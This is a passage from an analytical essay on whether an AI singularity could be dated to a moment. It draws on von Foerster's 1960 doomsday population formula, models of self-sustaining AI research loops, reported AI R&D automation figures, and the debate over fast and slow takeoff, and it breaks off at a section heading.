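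These two kinds of acceleration are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at 2% a year, and the growth rate itself doubles every 25 years. For the first 35 years, the quantity stays within 3% of a hyperbola that also starts at 1 and reaches infinity at year 50. Yet at year 50 the quantity is below 9, and nothing special happens then or later. Evidence that AI progress is speeding up is therefore not enough to show that the trend reaches infinity at a particular date.

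### Adding a brake

Even a hyperbolic trend loses its special point if something slows it down enough. In the 1998 comments on Vinge's essay that Robin Hanson collected, one contributor wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to race ahead of everyone else.

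A resistive term holds growth back more strongly as x increases. Adding one to the example gives dx/dt = 0.02x² − 0.00002x³. The second term takes away a thousandth of the growth when x is 1, a hundredth when x is 10, and all of it when x is 1,000. So x levels off at 1,000, and there is no date at which it becomes infinite.

| Year | Exponential, steady 2% | Growth rate doubling every 25 years | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic with the brake |
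|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 37.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 43.75 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 8.7 | Infinite | About 185 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 22 | No meaningful value | 1,000 |

The curve with the brake reaches 8 only about five weeks later than the curve without it. An economist with forty years of good data could not tell which curve the data followed, even though the curve without the brake goes to infinity and the other levels off.

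In this example the date would still be useful. The braked curve climbs from 100 to 990 in less than ten months, between years 49.7 and 50.5, so a forecast of an upheaval at year 50 would be accurate. But the forecast works only because the ceiling is so high. If the brake is a hundred times stronger, growth levels off at 10. The quantity then passes 2 in year 29, is just under 5 and rising gradually at year 50, and passes 9 in year 66.

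People who expect a singularity from hyperbolic growth therefore have to show both that growth is hyperbolic and that the ceiling is far away. Hutter tries to do this for computing. Like Kendiukhov, he expects physical limits to prevent infinite growth, but he thinks today's computers are so far below those limits that growth could still approximate a singularity reasonably well. He accepts that engineering difficulties might stop growth long before it reaches the limits, in which case the result might not count as a singularity.

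### The doomsday forecast of 1960

World population once seemed to follow a hyperbola that would reach infinity on a specific date. On 4 November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958.

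Crowding usually slows the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles, because the flies compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that humans might be different, because they communicate and can work together against nature. A larger population could then protect itself better and grow at a faster rate. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes their model as an equation in which growth is proportional to the population raised to a power that turns out to be almost exactly 2, which makes it nearly the same as the hyperbolic example above.

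The formula that best fitted their data was:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The paper said our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". The population estimates differed from the formula by about 7%, a close fit for two thousand years of patchy records.

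The fit did not justify naming a day, because the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, from 2021 to 2032. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reprints a passage from *Science* that explains the choice. According to the *New York Times* in 1960, von Foerster looked near the middle of this range for a suitable day and found a Friday the thirteenth that was also his birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

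Even the eleven-year range may be too narrow, because it assumes that the method and data behind it are sound. Other combinations of values can also look convincing. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve themselves, and suggests that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if they change the exponent to match.

Successive estimates of the doomsday date would have converged, which is an advantage over the singularity Kelly describes, which moves later when the chart is drawn later. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, given their formula and the evidence of his own time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If population had been growing exponentially, their estimates would have had no fixed date to converge on. They could converge because past growth was hyperbolic, regardless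 of how population grows afterwards.

### When population left the curve

Demographers disliked the paper. They pointed out, for instance, that the population could hardly double in less than the nine months it takes a baby to develop. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

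It lasted much longer than he expected. In 1975 James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby reported in the same journal that the world's population was "still ahead of schedule". Willms finds that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993, while *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure at around 2000. These dates differ partly because people have to decide how large a gap counts as leaving the curve. By 2020 the formula had clearly failed, since it gave more than 25 billion people for that year, and even in 2026 there were only a little over 8 billion.

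But growth had stopped being hyperbolic decades earlier. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that world population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and birth rates then began to fall. Kendiukhov puts the end of the hyperbolic trend at about 1970. For the formula to hold, the growth rate had to keep rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3% in 1994 and without limit after that, but it fell instead.

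Anyone who watched only the total population would have missed this for more than twenty years. The formula gave 2.8 billion people for 1960, when the actual population was about 3 billion, and during the 1960s the population grew faster than the formula required. The formula's total didn't catch up with the actual one until the 1990s. An observer of AI could make the same mistake by checking only whether a capability is at the predicted level, and not whether it is still accelerating as the prediction assumes.

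The date passed quietly in November 2026. The Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* brought researchers together in Vienna to discuss the merits and flaws of such predictions. Cohen said the prediction failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* wrongly says that he assumed exponential growth. Exponential growth at 2% a year from 3 billion people in 1960 would have produced a population of about 11 billion by 2026, but it would not have singled out any particular date.

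*Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* improves von Foerster's population equation by adding a term that slows growth, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician who studied growth under limited resources. The corrected model has no doomsday date, so its interactive version omits the control for setting that date that the original had.

### What a fitted date can show

For any date after its doomsday, von Foerster's formula requires raising a negative number to the power 0.99, which gives no real number. The simpler hyperbola gives x = −5 at year 60. Neither result is a plausible forecast. The population formula also fails for the distant past, where it gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The formula can describe population only within a limited range of dates, and it can't be used to work out what happens outside that range.

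Kendiukhov still thinks such models are useful. He quotes Johansen and Sornette, who wrote that singularities do not occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Population growth supports this only in part. There was an important change, but it was a slowdown that began about sixty years before the predicted date of November 2026 and spread over decades.

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev says in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that von Foerster's curve may nevertheless reflect a real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge and better technology, which helps more people survive. But much of the recent growth came from a fall in child deaths, which can't fall much further once few children die. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the same article, says the mistake was to treat a temporary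 pattern as a timeless law. He applies the warning to AI as well, arguing that current rates of progress may be real and important without making endlessly accelerating growth unavoidable.

A fitted date is therefore best understood as a deadline by which growth must have left the curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues used it this way. They argued that because such growth could not continue, people should build a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, perhaps by heavily taxing families with more than two children. According to Ediev, people's own preferences in effect serve as this control, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children.

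If a hyperbola fitted to AI progress goes to infinity in 2034, it follows at most that progress will stop fitting the curve by then. That might happen because machines have transformed the world, or because chip factories could not keep up in 2029.

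## A self-sustaining research loop as the threshold

Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a football field in Chicago. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite blocks with uranium inside. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, and the rest escape or hit material that absorbs them. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on how many neutrons each neutron produces, on average, in the next generation.

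Uranium gives off a few neutrons on its own. If each neutron produces half a neutron on average, a single stray one leads to a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., or two. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. The physicists built the pile layer by layer in a little over two weeks, then pulled out the last control rod in small steps. After each earlier step, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the final step it kept climbing, because each neutron was now producing slightly more than one other on average. The slow build-up had crossed a sharp threshold, although the pile looked the same and gave off only about half a watt.

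The best case for an identifiable singularity applies the same idea to AI research, where better AI helps produce still better AI. If each improvement leads on average to less than one further improvement of the same size, the effect dies away, and if it leads to more than one, the effect grows by itself. The threshold of one is set by where the loop's behavior changes, whereas Kurzweil could have chosen ten billion instead of a billion for his ratio. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, describes self-improvement as a threshold that people can in principle check: "Either a system is doing this, or it isn't."

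### Doublings that speed up or slow down

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what would happen once AI systems could do all the research that people now do at AI companies. It assumes that the amount of computer hardware stays fixed from then on, so progress can come only from better software, such as more efficient training methods.

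In one toy model, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. By then the easiest ideas have been found, and the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the workforce only doubles.

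Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes one and a half times as many as the one before. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every doubling after that takes three quarters as long as the previous one. In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into the first eight months, which is the hyperbolic growth described in the previous section. New ideas get harder to find in both versions. The outcome depends on whether the work needed for each doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

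Eth and Davidson measure this with *r*, the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of performance requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the previous doubling. Twice as many researchers share that work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last and 0.89 times as long. When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

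| *r* | Work per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

At an *r* of 0.8, software would still improve a thousandfold in about two years, which would seem very fast to anyone living through it. But progress would slow, with each doubling taking longer than the one before. At an *r* of 1.2, progress would speed up until *r* fell or something outside the model intervened.

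If *r* is already above one, the threshold comes on the day when AI takes over the last of the research. By then, *r* might have been above one for years while people did the work, just as good uranium and graphite can sit unused until someone stacks them high enough. The physicists in Chicago, by contrast, raised the average itself by pulling out the rod.

### Whether ideas get harder too quickly

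The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a loop could keep going. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are easy to catch and the rest are cleverer and live deeper. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and companies made up for it by spending far more and hiring far more people.

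This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but the chip example does not show that a loop would fade. At one doubling every two years, chip performance doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while an eighteenfold increase in research is about four doublings. Performance therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of research. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures, about seven for computing hardware in general and about five for the graphics chips that AI uses. If the chips had done the research, the workforce would have grown about three-millionfold, while the research needed to keep up the pace grew eighteenfold.

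Chips did not do the research, and software may not resemble hardware. Thorstad also argues that a singularity needs fast growth to last while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, but many things that grow quickly for a time then slow down, as world population did. He thinks that predicting such extraordinary sustained growth requires strong evidence. The arithmetic does not resolve this objection, because a value of *r* above one today would not show that *r* will stay above one.

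### The estimates straddle one

Researchers can estimate *r* before any loop exists by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the human research effort grew. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by the research group Epoch AI. For programs that recognise images, Epoch's median estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles.

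Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. The image estimate covers only training efficiency, and leaves out improvements that let a system do entirely new things or make better use of a model after training. Allowing for these, they arrive at a range of about 1 to 4. However, past software researchers also had a growing number of computers to experiment on, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra computers. Because the loop is assumed to run without additional computers, Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2.

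The threshold lies within that range. In the table, a thousandfold improvement takes 85 years at one end of the range and a little over three months at the other. Eth and Davidson conclude only that a software explosion seems "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people do not prevent it.

Much of the doubt comes from two physical limits. The first is that researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once. But better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can learn a lot about large systems from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. The second limit is that training a leading model can take months, however clever the researchers are. A laboratory could still use part of each efficiency gain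 to shorten training. After a thirtyfold improvement in training efficiency, it could train a model ten times larger in effective terms in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson think that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they regard both limits as open questions.

### How much of the research AI does

In the model, AI does all the research, and no company claims to have reached that point. AI's share of the work has been rising in small steps, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes. In the company's early days, people wrote code and documents themselves. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 agents were editing whole files.

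In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a first attempt to measure that share. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, works out a solution, tests it and puts it to use with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" the work.

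By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. Anthropic was therefore clearly short of the threshold under the strict condition that AI does everything.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels.

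These figures call for caution because the company used its own product to grade its use of that product. Distinguishing "large parts under close direction" from "most of it under supervision" also takes judgement, and two careful graders could disagree about a task in which an engineer stepped in four times. If the graders applied the same standard throughout, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come from lenient grading alone. But an increase in the index from 49% to 50% would be much less informative.

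In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post published on 6 September about how AI is driving research inside the company, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the company's definition of this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day they worked themselves.

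That figure counts time worked, not results, so it doesn't mean each person has gained the equivalent of three extra researchers. An agent that spends a day on an idea that fails adds as much to the figure as one that spends the day finding a better training method. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI still treats the fully automated researcher as a future goal, with a target date of March 2028.

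### From a share of the work to its speed

Automating a large share of the work can bring only a small gain in speed. Suppose AI did 26% of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The work would take 74% as long as before, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, in which the parts that nobody has sped up come to dominate the total time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit as Claude wrote more of the company's code and the time people needed to review it became the bottleneck.

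In a risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

Tests of what AI can do by itself give mixed results. Shivam reports that in an internal Anthropic test of speeding up training code, the company's Mythos Preview model averaged a 52-fold improvement, against about fourfold for a skilled person. The Decoder describes a harder test by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Programmers have competed to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models the code from a recent record and let each spend up to $10,000, but they made only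 small contributions. The tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that people had already found most of the easy improvements to NanoGPT. An AI company's own training code is probably closer to NanoGPT's in this respect, and a self-sustaining research loop would have to keep improving it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) notes that a growing AI share does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement, and that a change to one component need not make a system better at research. It also points out that the improving system need not be a single program rewriting its own code, since people, AI agents and computers can form a loop together. *From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026) requires gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce the next. By that criterion, one model that speeds up work on its successor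 is not enough. Observers would also have to see whether the successor does the same for the model after it, and by then the threshold would be one or two model generations in the past.

### A threshold for a loop that still includes people

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out where the threshold lies when people still do part of the research. Their term for what lies beyond it is self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress speeds up even if nobody adds more staff or more chips. It occurs if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

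- how much algorithms improve for each 1% increase in research effort, which plays the same role as *r*
- how much research effort effectively increases for each 1% improvement in AI capabilities
- how much AI capabilities improve for each 1% improvement in algorithms.

In Eth and Davidson's model, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers. The last two numbers then multiply to one, so the whole product is just *r*. While people still do much of the work, better AI adds less to the research effort, so the product is smaller. It could still pass one while people do some of the research. It could also stay below one after AI has taken over all of it, if ideas get harder to find too quickly. The day AI takes over all the research and the day the loop begins to sustain itself are therefore different candidates for the moment, and either could come first.

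Cunningham and colleagues then give rough estimates. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so reaching a given level of ability takes a third of the computing power it took a year before. Research staff and computers for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the first number is about one. They measure capabilities by taking the exponential of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests, because the index rises by a fixed number of points when computing power grows by a fixed ratio. With this measure, the third number is about 6.5.

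The product then exceeds one if the second number is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

No one has measured that directly. As a rough check, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. By April 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Each point therefore seems to have raised productivity by about 9%, which compounds to a factor of four over 16 points, whereas 15% per point would have compounded to a factor of more than nine. The paper concludes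 that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

### How far the 9% can be trusted

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold estimate is probably too high. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and research needs more than engineers' time. If Anthropic's own ceiling of a twofold speed-up is right, each of the sixteen points accounted for a speed-up of at most about 4%, and the loop is much further from the threshold.

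On the other hand, the current figure could be higher than 9%, because 9% is an average over more than a year and, according to the paper, the true figure is probably rising. If it rose steadily from zero to 18% per point, its average would also be about 9%, and it would have passed 15% before the end of the period. So an average below the threshold does not show that the latest models are below it.

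The threshold could also be in the wrong place. Besides the threefold figure, the paper lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year when everything that goes into a model is counted. If research effort still only triples, the first number rises from one to about 2.1, and each point on the index needs to add only about 7% to research effort instead of 15%, so the same 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would lower the first number again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, though nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on this.

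Depending on the published figures used, the same formula can therefore put the loop above or below one. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), called the calculation "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want the companies to publish more data, including their spending on staff, experiments and AI agents. Better data would narrow the range, but a change as small as one from 14% to 15% per point would remain very hard to detect.

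People also mean different things by "recursive self-improvement", the name they give this threshold. According to METR, some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for improvement without people. It began years ago in the first sense, may or may not have begun in the second, and had not begun in the third by August 2026. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid using the phrase as a technical term.

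### Passing one without noticing

Fermi could tell within minutes whether each neutron led, on average, to more than one in the next generation, because his counters recorded so many neutrons and the generations were so short. AI companies release a few generations of leading models a year. If one model contributes more to its successor than the last one did, the reason could be a stronger research loop or a single lucky idea, and a handful of cases is too few to tell which.

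A loop that had only just passed the threshold would also look almost the same as one that had not. In Eth and Davidson's model, with a first doubling of one month, ten doublings take 9.7 months if *r* is 1.01 and 10.3 months if it is 0.99. Progress in the first loop is speeding up and would reach infinity after twelve years, while progress in the second is slowing down. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same result with a more detailed model. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, which compares how strongly a gain in ability feeds back into research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When this number passes one, small gains that used to fade start to grow, at first very slowly.

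In Burtsev's model, a laboratory that hires more people and buys more computers makes faster progress without changing the reproduction number, because both the feedback and the growing difficulty arrive sooner. A very fast year is therefore not a sign that the loop has closed, and he concludes that the slope of a benchmark chart cannot show whether it has. Researchers would have to compare successive generations and see whether each gain in ability is becoming more effective at producing the next.

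The threshold is also not tied to any particular level of intelligence. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, peaks slightly above one and falls back below one well before AI reaches human level. People living through it might never know that the loop had sustained itself for a while. Yet human-level AI arrives after about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. In another scenario, the number never reaches one, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by more than twenty years. If the singularity is the moment when the loop sustains itself, it happens too early to matter much in the first scenario and never happens in the second.

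Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary spurts because AI will probably improve some parts of the work much more than others. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, even making that one free would only halve the total cost. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. An acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose results computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI research could then speed itself up for years while the system in the insurance company's claims department kept repeating its mistakes.

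Companies may cross the threshold together without any of them crossing it alone. In Burtsev's model, companies learn from one another's papers, software and former employees. Suppose a typical improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.8 further improvements there and 0.3 at the other. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but across both companies each improvement leads to 1.1 more. Someone who searched either company's records would not find a day when each improvement there began leading, on average, to more than one other at the same company.

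The loop's strength, *r*, could pass one at an exact time even if nobody could measure it precisely, but only if *r* has an exact value. Unlike a count of neutrons, that value depends on how one compares a model that is cheaper to run with a model that can do something new. Eth and Davidson treat a new ability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's total output of thought as doubling its efficiency would. Reasonable people could make that comparison differently. The choice would hardly matter for a loop with an *r* of 3, but near the threshold different comparisons would give values on opposite sides of one.

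People might also hold the loop close to the threshold for years. Operators of nuclear reactors do this on purpose, since a reactor runs at steady power when each neutron produces exactly one more. Eth and Davidson suggest that something similar could happen to AI by accident. Just as governments imposed restrictions during the COVID pandemic when infections rose and lifted them when infections fell, people might put up barriers when AI progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was already asking AI companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If companies and governments kept intervening and relaxing, the loop could cross the threshold several times, and historians would have to decide which crossing, if any, to call the singularity.

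## Whether a fast transition would amount to a moment

If a self-improvement loop hovered near the threshold for runaway growth for years, it would cross it several times, and historians would have to choose which crossing to count. If the loop ran away within a few days, they might not need to choose. A vague boundary can fall within so short a period that its exact position doesn't matter. Historians date the fall of the Berlin Wall to 9 November 1989, although the guards opened different border crossings at different times that evening.

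### Four days or twenty-eight years

Suppose four historians each date the start of the singularity to a different event. Those events could all fall within a week or be spread over a generation.

| Event | Fast transition | Slow transition |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over the last of the research on AI | Monday, 9 a.m. | 2031 |
| A system outdoes the best people in practically every field | Monday, 9 p.m. | 2038 |
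| Scientists can no longer follow the machines' work | Wednesday, 6 a.m. | 2046 |
| Machines have changed how most people live | Friday, 9 a.m. | 2059 |

The historians disagree about the meaning of "singularity" just as much in both histories. In the fast history, though, their dates are at most four days apart, so they could all give the same week in a textbook. Their dates in the slow history span 28 years, and they cannot agree on the decade.

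Speed would not make the boundary sharp, just as it did not give the riot an exact first second. It would only make the disagreement about when the transition began too small to matter for most purposes. A government that had promised to switch off the data centres when the singularity began would be an exception, because it would need to know the hour.

Whether a transition is short enough to count as a moment also depends on the observer. In 2010 Vinge suggested the Cambrian Explosion as a precedent for the singularity. A great variety of complex animals appeared "suddenly" about half a billion years ago, but this took millions of years. From far enough in the future, even the slow history in the table would look like a moment. But to a machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person, the 96 hours of the fast history would feel like eleven years.

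### Vinge's hard takeoff

In his 1993 essay, Vinge imagined that the world's machines might seem to wake up all at once. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, and said he could offer only analogies. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said a hard takeoff would happen in "perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors". He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, and found it hard to be optimistic about because events might move too fast for anyone to plan.

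Gizmodo quotes a later version of the idea, in which a research group tries out variations on a general theory until one experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. Vinge gave two reasons for taking this seriously: malicious software can spread very quickly, as the Slammer worm did in 2003, and early humans could change their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals.

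Neither reason is enough to show that the transition would take only hours. Slammer copied a fixed program onto existing computers, so it shows how fast software can spread, not how fast it can improve. The comparison with early humans supports a ratio of speeds but not a length of time. If machines changed the world a thousand times faster than people do, they would get through a century of change in about five weeks, which is still nine times Vinge's limit.

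### A slow stage before the fast one

Even a transition that ends quickly may have a long beginning. In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Yudkowsky divided the singularity into two stages. The first, Horizon, starts when the first mind beyond the human range "begins complicating history". Progress speeds up, wealth grows and societies come under strain, and this can go on for a generation. Towards the end, programmers spend perhaps a year writing an AI that can improve itself. In the second stage, Transcend, each improvement leads to the next without stopping, and the whole stage might take a fraction of a second.

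If "the singularity" means Transcend, it has a precise moment. But Yudkowsky counted Horizon as part of the singularity, and its start is hard to date. He said it could begin with a specialist that surpasses people in at least one area. IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion the year before Yudkowsky wrote. He presumably meant something broader but did not say how broad.

The same difficulty arises in a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes. In this model, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. People who set the threshold at a thousandfold gain or more would all choose a date in the last three days, so they would barely disagree. Someone who requires only a doubling would choose a date more than ten months earlier. The argument from speed works only if every reasonable threshold falls on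 the steep part of the curve.

### More's Surge

The philosopher Max More wrote in a 1998 comment on the same essay that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He accepted that machines would match human intelligence but doubted that the world would then change overnight.

His first doubt was whether AI systems could quickly make themselves much more intelligent. He thought that speeding up a mind that thinks like a person would be easy but would not make it wiser, and that such a mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Cognitive scientists have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to make people much cleverer, so he saw no reason why AI systems at that level should immediately do the same for themselves. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

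More's second doubt applies even if superintelligence arrives in a single step. To change the world, a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough for productivity gains to show. He expected change to speed up impressively, but without a sudden jump. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology when the superintelligence appeared, since these would remove much of the delay in physical work.

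On More's account, the events in the first and last rows of the table could occur far apart in time. A laboratory might be able to give the hour its system became superintelligent, while a farmer might notice no change for ten years. Whether the singularity had a moment would then depend on whether "singularity" refers to the machine becoming superintelligent or to its effects on the world.

Yudkowsky agrees with More about the delays. He remarked in a discussion that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that nearly all the remaining time was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). More concludes from such delays that the effects of superintelligence will be gradual, whereas Yudkowsky concludes that AI will have modest effects until a system is capable enough to bypass the bureaucracy, and sudden effects after that. Old examples of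 computers in offices can't settle this disagreement, because those computers couldn't bypass the organisations that used them.

### Whether the rush could last

To amount to a moment, a fast transition also has to keep going. If it stopped halfway, the world might enter the borderline region in a week and then stay there for thirty years. Thorstad's objections to sustained self-improvement are therefore relevant to dating the singularity, as well as to whether it will happen. He argues that ideas get harder to find, and gives several other reasons to expect a slowdown.

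One is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Another is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers cannot keep shrinking them for long. Both points apply less to a loop that improves only software and runs on existing chips, the case Eth and Davidson studied.

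Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of 33 million times, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. But whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale used to measure them. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means a player is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so the ratio grows exponentially when the rating rises linearly.

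Thorstad is more persuasive when he examines the arguments for a sustained intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he cited Alan Turing, who was only a little more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, which an average person could not. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Chalmers also treats intelligence and a talent for design as the same thing, although Turing had contemporaries who were cleverer but much less able to design such a machine.

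None of this rules out a short burst of growth. Thorstad allows that research may take us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. He is arguing against the claim that growth will continue until machines are as far above people as people are above mice. A jump that stopped well short of that could still take the world past all four events in the table.

### Christiano's test

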